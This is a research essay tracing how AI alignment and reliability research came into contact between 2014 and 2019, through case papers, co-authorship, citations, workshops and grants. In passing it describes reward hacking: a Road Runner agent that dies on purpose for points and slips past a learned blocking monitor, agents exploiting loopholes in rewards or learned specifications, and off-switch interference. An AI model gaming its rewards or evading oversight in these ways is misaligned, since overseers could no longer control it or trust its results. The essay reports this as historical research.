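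An embedding should handle this better than a word count because it takes account of each word's context. But abstracts are short, and many begin with a sentence about why the topic matters, so a new opening about "AI safety" could make a paper's abstract more similar to those in alignment research even if its methods and results stayed the same. An analyst could check for this by deleting these opening sentences and recalculating the embeddings. If the two fields' abstracts became less similar, much of their original similarity would have come from how authors introduced their work.

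Text can also show which field moved towards the other. In an exploratory analysis, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used Sentence-BERT to embed papers from their text, so citations did not influence the result. For each year, they used cosine similarity to compare the safety papers with the average ethics paper, and the ethics papers with the average safety paper. The two fields became more similar over time, mainly because safety papers moved closer to the average ethics paper.

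They warn that AI writing tools may have made recent papers sound more alike, though this would not have affected papers from 2014 to 2019. Their averages cover all years, so the safety papers might also have moved closer to the average ethics paper simply because both fields had started to study language models. Reliability and alignment papers could have become more alike before 2020 in the same way, as both fields took up deep neural networks.

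A third field, such as machine translation, would be a useful comparison because it adopted neural networks in the same years. If alignment papers came to resemble machine translation papers as quickly as they came to resemble robustness papers, the adoption of neural networks would be enough to explain the change. A faster shift towards the language of robustness papers would suggest that alignment researchers had become more interested in robustness problems, or at least in the field's terms.

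## Papers that joined the two sides, 2014 to 2019

Only the papers themselves can show what the contact between the two fields consisted of, because counts of joint papers and citations leave this out. Six papers from 2016 to 2018 show how varied the contact was, though they are far too few to measure how common it was.

The oldest of the six papers is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda by Amodei and colleagues. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents using people's choices between short video clips. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person block a game-playing agent's worst moves. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built miniature test worlds for safety problems. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018)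 proposed a contest to build an image classifier that never makes a confident mistake. The sixth is Leike and colleagues' paper on reward modelling.

Five of these papers are about alignment. The contest paper is about robustness, but one of its authors, Paul Christiano, also works on alignment. The papers were chosen because the two fields seem to meet in them, so they will show more contact than a random sample would. The results below illustrate patterns but can't be used to estimate rates.

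For this count, an author comes from the other field if any of the six reference lists includes an earlier paper of theirs in that field. A citation is *substantive* if deleting it would remove a method, a definition or an explanation from the paper, and *background* otherwise. If a paper cites the other field several times, only the most substantive citation counts.

| Paper | Authors | Authors from the other field | Most substantial use of the other field |
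|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems* | 6, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley | Jacob Steinhardt, on a broad definition | Methods for safe exploration (does work) |
| *Human Preferences* | 6, mostly from OpenAI and DeepMind | None found | None |
| *Trial without Error* | 4, from Oxford and Stanford | None found | Adversarial examples, to explain a failure (does work) |
| *AI Safety Gridworlds* | 8, from DeepMind | None found | A safety constraint that defines one test world (does work) |
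| *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* | 6, from Google Brain and OpenAI | Christiano and Tom Brown | None |
| *Scalable agent alignment* | 6, from DeepMind and Mila | None found | Methods for constraints, attacks and proofs (does work) |

The contest paper is the clearest joint paper in the sample, but it has no cross-field citations. Leike and colleagues found more uses for reliability research than anyone else here, though none of the group seems to have come from that field. A co-authorship network would therefore show the contest paper as the point of contact, while a citation map would show Leike and colleagues' paper.

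### Authors who worked in both fields

In most earlier work on adversarial examples, an attacker could change each pixel of a labelled picture only slightly. A classifier that withstands such changes may still misclassify a rotated picture. Brown and colleagues planned a contest in which attackers could submit any image that the human judges unanimously labelled a bird or unanimously labelled a bicycle. The classifier could answer "bird" or "bicycle" or abstain, but a single confident mistake would defeat it. To rule out classifiers that always abstained, the contest also required 80% accuracy on ordinary pictures. The first classifier to remain undefeated for 90 days would win half the prize money.

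Five of the six authors worked at Google Brain, and Christiano worked at OpenAI. Brown and colleagues cite 16 works, on image classifiers, attacks, confidence estimates and similar subjects. They cite no alignment research, not even *Concrete Problems*, which Christiano had co-written. Their aim of ruling out every confident mistake, including accidental ones, may come partly from alignment researchers' interest in worst cases, but they don't say where they got the idea.

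Six authors have 15 co-authorship ties among them. If Christiano is the only alignment researcher in the group, 5 of those ties join the two fields. But Brown had also co-written the paper on human preferences a year earlier. If Brown counts as an alignment researcher too, 8 ties join the fields, because Brown and Christiano are each tied to the four robustness researchers. On that labelling, Brown moved from alignment to robustness rather than being recruited into alignment. That order is based on only six papers, though, and Brown may have published on robustness earlier.

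Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, fits the usual idea of recruitment better. In 2012, Steinhardt and Russ Tedrake published a paper on verifying systems subject to random disturbances, and by 2015 Steinhardt was writing about long-term and short-term challenges in AI safety. Christiano, another co-author of *Concrete Problems*, had written a paper on cooperation between programs with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in 2014. *Concrete Problems* therefore arguably connects a verification researcher with an alignment researcher, but only if verification includes work on control systems, the subject of the 2012 paper, and not just neural networks.

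Pieter Abbeel wrote none of the six papers but appears repeatedly in their reference lists. In 2012, Abbeel co-wrote a paper on safe exploration. In 2016, Abbeel, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan published a paper on robots that have to learn a person's goals while helping to achieve them. In 2017, the same four published a paper on whether a robot would let people switch it off. That year Abbeel also wrote about adversarial attacks on reinforcement learners with Ian Goodfellow and others. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which Abbeel wrote with Joshua Achiam, David Held and Aviv Tamar, presented a method for safe reinforcement learning. Publishing in both fields in the same year makes Abbeel look much more like a link between them than someone who moved from one to the other.

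The reference lists also contain a joint paper that a search for "safety" might miss. In 2018 Jan Leike, Pushmeet Kohli and four others published a paper on teaching agents to follow instructions in ordinary language. Kohli was also publishing on the verification of neural networks that year, so the paper links the two fields. But both men worked at DeepMind and the paper wasn't about verification. It shows that they worked together, but not whether they exchanged ideas about proofs.

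Twenty-five people wrote the six papers. Shared authors connect five of them, but *Trial without Error* has no authors in common with the others. Removing Christiano doesn't separate the contest paper from the other four, because Brown still connects it to the paper on preferences, but removing both does. The isolation of *Trial without Error* depends on which papers are included. One of its authors, Owain Evans, had written a workshop paper with Leike and David Krueger in 2016, and adding that paper would connect all six.

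### Methods from safe reinforcement learning

Amodei and colleagues relied on reliability research most heavily in their discussion of exploration. They called it arguably the most studied of their problems and referred readers to two surveys, including García and Fernández's. They described six approaches. One is to let an agent explore freely within limits where any mistake is recoverable. For example, a quadcopter far from the ground can try almost anything because a person or another program will have time to rescue it. Another is to ask a person before every risky action, but the agent may need to act too often or too quickly for that.

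Saunders and colleagues tested this last approach. A person watched an agent learn an Atari game and replaced any move that would have led to a "catastrophe", such as letting the paddle get too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. The researchers used the person's decisions to train a neural network, which took over the blocking after about four and a half hours. The agent mastered Pong without causing any catastrophes. A comparison agent received large penalties for catastrophes, but nothing blocked it from causing them. It never stopped causing them, because it kept forgetting the penalties.

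They also worked out how much of a person's time the scheme would take:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time the person needs to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of attempted catastrophes the network needs to learn from. For Pong, the total is 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. An agent that had already learned to be careful might attempt a catastrophe only once in 100,000 observations, and the same training would take about 110 days. So an experiment in safe reinforcement learning ran into a problem from the alignment side of the *Concrete Problems* agenda, which the paper calls scalable oversight.

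Leike, Martic and colleagues took one of their test worlds almost ready-made from the older literature. In all of these worlds, an agent moves around a small board and receives a reward R, while the researchers judge it by a performance function R* that it can't see. They call the problem one of robustness if R and R* are the same, and one of specification if they differ. In the robustness world that tests safe exploration, a robot has to cross an island without touching the water. At each step it observes c(s), its distance from the nearest water, which it must keep above zero even while it is still learning. They chose this formulation from several in the literature on safe exploration, so the research they cited shaped the test itself.

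Two standard agents learned to cross the island, but both first stepped into the water more than 100 times because neither could use c(s). Leike, Martic and colleagues suggested several remedies, including the human blocking scheme and *Constrained Policy Optimization*. They noted that the older literature had explored such ideas in detail, but they had seen little work combining them with deep reinforcement learning.

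"AI Safety Gridworlds" (2017) took up a problem from reliability research but concluded that specification problems, such as a faulty reward, should probably have higher priority. It argued that an agent that becomes more robust usually collects more reward, so it has an incentive to overcome robustness problems, but a faulty reward gives it no incentive to correct the fault. This argument fits the paper's island environment poorly, because the robot there learns to avoid the water by falling in, and a real robot might not survive the first fall. Alignment researchers could evidently adopt a reliability problem without adopting that field's view of its importance, and a full merger would require more than that.

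A year later, Leike and colleagues treated methods from the two fields as versions of the same solution. They worried that a penalty for dangerous actions might fail because a larger reward could outweigh it. If an agent loses 10 points for a forbidden action but then gains 15 by exploiting a loophole, it still gains 5 points overall. Blocking the action removes that incentive, and they cited two ways to do this. *Trial without Error* blocks individual actions, while *Constrained Policy Optimization* enforces constraints whenever the agent updates its policy.

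### Adversarial examples and learned rewards

The human blocking scheme didn't prevent every death in the game Road Runner, where the agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of an easy level. An early version of the blocking network usually stopped this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to go to the top right corner of the screen and wait for the Coyote to kill it. The network presumably didn't block this because the position looked so different from its training images.

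Saunders and colleagues used Goodfellow's research to explain the failure. The agent's random exploration was in effect a search for adversarial examples that would fool the network guarding it. Without the idea of an adversarial example, the failure would have looked like an ordinary gap in the training data. After they spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the network, the death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without any oversight. By contrast, they cited García and Fernández only as background, to note that "safe" reinforcement learning has several definitions before giving their own.

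The paper on human preferences could have made a similar connection but didn't. Christiano and colleagues showed people two clips of an agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and asked which they preferred. They trained a neural network to predict these choices by assigning each moment a reward. If the rewards in the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

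exp(R₁) ÷ (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If the first clip's total predicted reward is 1 higher than the second's, for example, a person should prefer the first about 73% of the time. The agent then learned to maximise the predicted rewards. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

The method failed in tests where all the comparisons came from the start of training. In these tests, a program that knew the true reward made the comparisons in place of people. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless volleys. It was maximising a learned reward in situations where the reward network had little or no training. A robustness researcher would probably have recognised this as distributional shift, and perhaps as related to adversarial examples. Christiano and colleagues cited *Concrete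 Problems* on this point, but none of their 45 references is to research on safe reinforcement learning, robustness or verification.

Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg also co-wrote the 2018 paper on reward modelling, which connects reliability research with alignment. Its introduction mentions adversarial inputs only in passing, but the paper later discusses adversarial training, a defence in which a network learns from altered inputs. Leike and colleagues called this the most effective defence so far and cited Aleksander Madry and colleagues, among others.

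They then extended the idea from pictures to rewards. They proposed training agents to look for weaknesses in the learned reward, so that a user could review the failures and correct them. For this they cited the contest paper, because its unrestricted attacks had shown how hard it is to define an adversarial input in general. They also cited *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, which was then under anonymous review. The contest paper cites no alignment research, but alignment researchers were using it within two months.

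Leike and colleagues proposed this research programme in late 2018 but ran no experiments to test it. Even when a proposal relies on the work it cites, the citation may never lead to joint research. Still, the same three people had come to use reliability research much more. They cited none in the preferences paper of June 2017, drew on it for the gridworlds that November, and built part of the 2018 programme on it. A yearly count of cross-citations would show this change only as a few more links.

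### Verification as a model and as a tool

*Concrete Problems* makes its most surprising use of verification research in its discussion of side effects, which is part of the alignment half of the agenda. To stop a robot from knocking over vases, a designer could penalise it for any difference between the present state of the room and the state the room would be in if the robot had done nothing. This is better than comparing the room with its original state, which would lead the robot to try to prevent every change, including those made by other people.

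Doing nothing can also be dangerous if, for instance, the robot is carrying a heavy box. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested comparing the robot's behavior with a known safe policy and improving on that policy. They called this "somewhat reminiscent" of reachability analysis, in which a system improves its performance as long as a known cautious policy can always bring it back to safety. The citation falls between the two categories because they drew an analogy to the method but didn't apply it.

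One of the reachability papers they cited was by John Lygeros, Claire Tomlin and Shankar Sastry. Sastry also co-wrote *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* with Sanjit Seshia and Dorsa Sadigh. It appeared in 2016, in the same month as *Concrete Problems*. The following year, Leike, Martic and colleagues cited *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, but only in a list of topics they had left out as harder to turn into test worlds. That list also includes a 2017 paper by Guy Katz and four others, who also wrote *Reluplex* that year. A program that matched references by first author and year could easily confuse the two papers.

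Leike and colleagues cited *Reluplex* and hoped to use verification to prove, for example, that an agent would not interfere with its off-switch. Other researchers had since verified networks with more than a million parameters, so Leike and colleagues thought it might soon be possible to verify reinforcement learners of practical size. Because nobody can write down everything a user wants, a second network would have to learn the specification, and any proof would only be as good as what that network had learned.

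They also saw a danger for verification researchers. A network trained to be easier to verify might learn to exploit loopholes in the learned specification, just as an agent exploits loopholes in its reward. They suggested a remedy from alignment research, which was to keep updating the specification with user feedback. This is the only case in the sample where alignment researchers offered verification researchers something in return, and it would count as merging only if verification researchers had adopted the remedy.

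### Citations from reliability research

These examples mostly show what alignment researchers took from reliability research. There is some evidence that one idea, the human blocking scheme, went the other way. Goecks and colleagues (2018), in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, described it as an example of learning from interventions. They wrote that it could train agents "without a single catastrophe", which is true of two of the three games. They treated the scheme simply as safe reinforcement learning, which was its subject.

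*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) cites both *Trial without Error* and the paper on human preferences. Judging by its title, human intervention is part of the method, so it may well build on *Trial without Error*. Both citations concern people supervising machines, a subject the two fields already shared, and neither is evidence that reliability researchers had taken up problems such as off-switches or reward hacking.

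The gridworlds later reached both audiences. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists them first among its benchmarks and describes them as grids with obstacles for evaluating safe reinforcement learning algorithms. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses text versions of them to test language models and keeps the distinction between the reward and the hidden performance function. The 2022 review came after the period, so it can't show that the fields had merged by 2019. But it suggests that a neighbouring field can adopt a paper's benchmark as standard without adopting its original purpose.

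A matching sample of reliability papers would show how common such citations were. Good candidates are *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, *Constrained Policy Optimization*, *Reluplex*, Madry and colleagues' paper on adversarial training, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* and *Benchmarking Safe Exploration*. *Constrained Policy Optimization* already counts as a joint paper under the rule used here, because Abbeel had published on alignment the year before.

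*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* first appeared as a preprint in June 2016, but its current reference list includes a journal article from 2017, so its authors must have revised it. Any citation of an alignment paper in the current version may therefore be later than the preprint's date suggests. Anyone counting citations by year would need to compare the versions.

### Workshops and acknowledgements

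Researchers can also influence each other without writing a paper together. Jonathan Uesato, who worked with Kohli on verification and adversarial attacks, wrote none of the six papers but is thanked in three of them for comments or conversations. A co-authorship network would not show these connections. But acknowledgements are weak evidence of influence, because people thank generously. Leike and colleagues thanked 38 people, including Kohli and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and didn't say what each had contributed.

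Ideas may also have passed between the two sides through workshops. *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* was held at ICML in 2016 and also at NeurIPS. At the ICML workshop, Shalini Ghosh and colleagues presented a paper on repairing a trained model so that it meets a safety requirement. Amodei and colleagues cited it as one way to make stronger promises about how a system will behave in unfamiliar conditions. It is the only one of their 170 references that names this workshop. They may have learned of the idea through the workshop, or they may already have known Ghosh's work.

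Goodfellow was in contact with alignment researchers before he spoke at SafeAI and the ICLR workshop on safe machine learning in 2019. Amodei and colleagues had thanked him for discussions in 2016, and he and Christiano had published the contest paper in 2018. His invitations to speak were therefore more likely a result of this contact than a sign that the workshops were introducing robustness researchers to alignment.

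Organisers also decide whom to invite, and if they want the fields to meet, the list of speakers will look more mixed than the fields are. Victoria Krakovna, who wrote the report on the ICLR workshop, had co-written the gridworlds paper and so already had an interest in combining reliability and alignment problems. The submitted papers are better evidence, and Krakovna counted few on alignment. Better evidence still would be whether the speakers and authors wrote papers over the next two years with anyone they had first met at the workshop.

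### Grants and changes of topic

Funding may also lead researchers to change topic. The Future of Life Institute ran a grant programme in 2015, after its open letter, and two of the six papers acknowledge money from that programme. Both give grant numbers, so a historian could look up the date of each award and what the applicants had promised to do.

According to the acknowledgements, the grant supported all four authors on *Trial without Error*. On *Concrete Problems*, it supported only Christiano, who also did a minority of the work as a contractor for OpenAI and another organisation. A database that recorded funding by paper would wrongly count his five co-authors, including three Google employees, as recipients.

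Neither grant seems to have recruited anyone from reliability research. Christiano was working with alignment researchers by 2014, before the programme existed. The other grant, from an institute concerned with the long-term risks of AI, paid for an experiment that Goecks and colleagues then cited as safe reinforcement learning research. If anything, that grant led alignment researchers towards a reliability problem.

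Reliability researchers who received grants would be the more useful cases. An analyst could compare the topics of each recipient's papers from before the award with those of papers begun at least a year after it, since earlier ones would probably have been under way already. If recipients wrote alignment papers only after the award, that would be consistent with recruitment.

Applicants who failed to get a grant would make the best comparison, because they were also interested enough to apply. Suppose alignment makes up 5% of both groups' papers before the awards, then rises to 25% among recipients and 15% among unsuccessful applicants. Half of the recipients' 20-point increase would then probably have happened without the money. The other half might still overstate the grants' effect, because the institute may have chosen the applicants most committed to changing direction.

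Relabelling existing research could produce the same result. The institute's letter pointed to the research priorities of Russell and colleagues, who gave two examples of progress in verification. One was seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers had checked mathematically against a formal specification. The other was a programme to build highly reliable software, run by the American defence research agency DARPA. Both were existing projects in ordinary software engineering. A verification researcher could therefore have presented work already in progress as a contribution to beneficial AI, adding a paragraph about future systems to the next paper and acknowledging the institute.

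To detect this, the analyst would have to classify papers by their methods and experiments, without looking at the introduction or the acknowledgements. If alignment accounted for 25% of recipients' later papers judged by their introductions but only 7% judged by their experiments, most of the apparent change would be in wording. Earlier drafts and talks would also help, since a project already under way before the award can't have started because of it. The analyst could also check what recipients worked on after the money ran out, since those who returned to their old topics may have worked on alignment only for the funding.

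The US Army Research Laboratory funded the 2019 paper that cites both *Trial without Error* and the paper on human preferences, under an agreement that appears from its number to date from 2010. Funding from the alignment side is therefore unlikely to explain those citations, and the authors probably just found the two papers useful.
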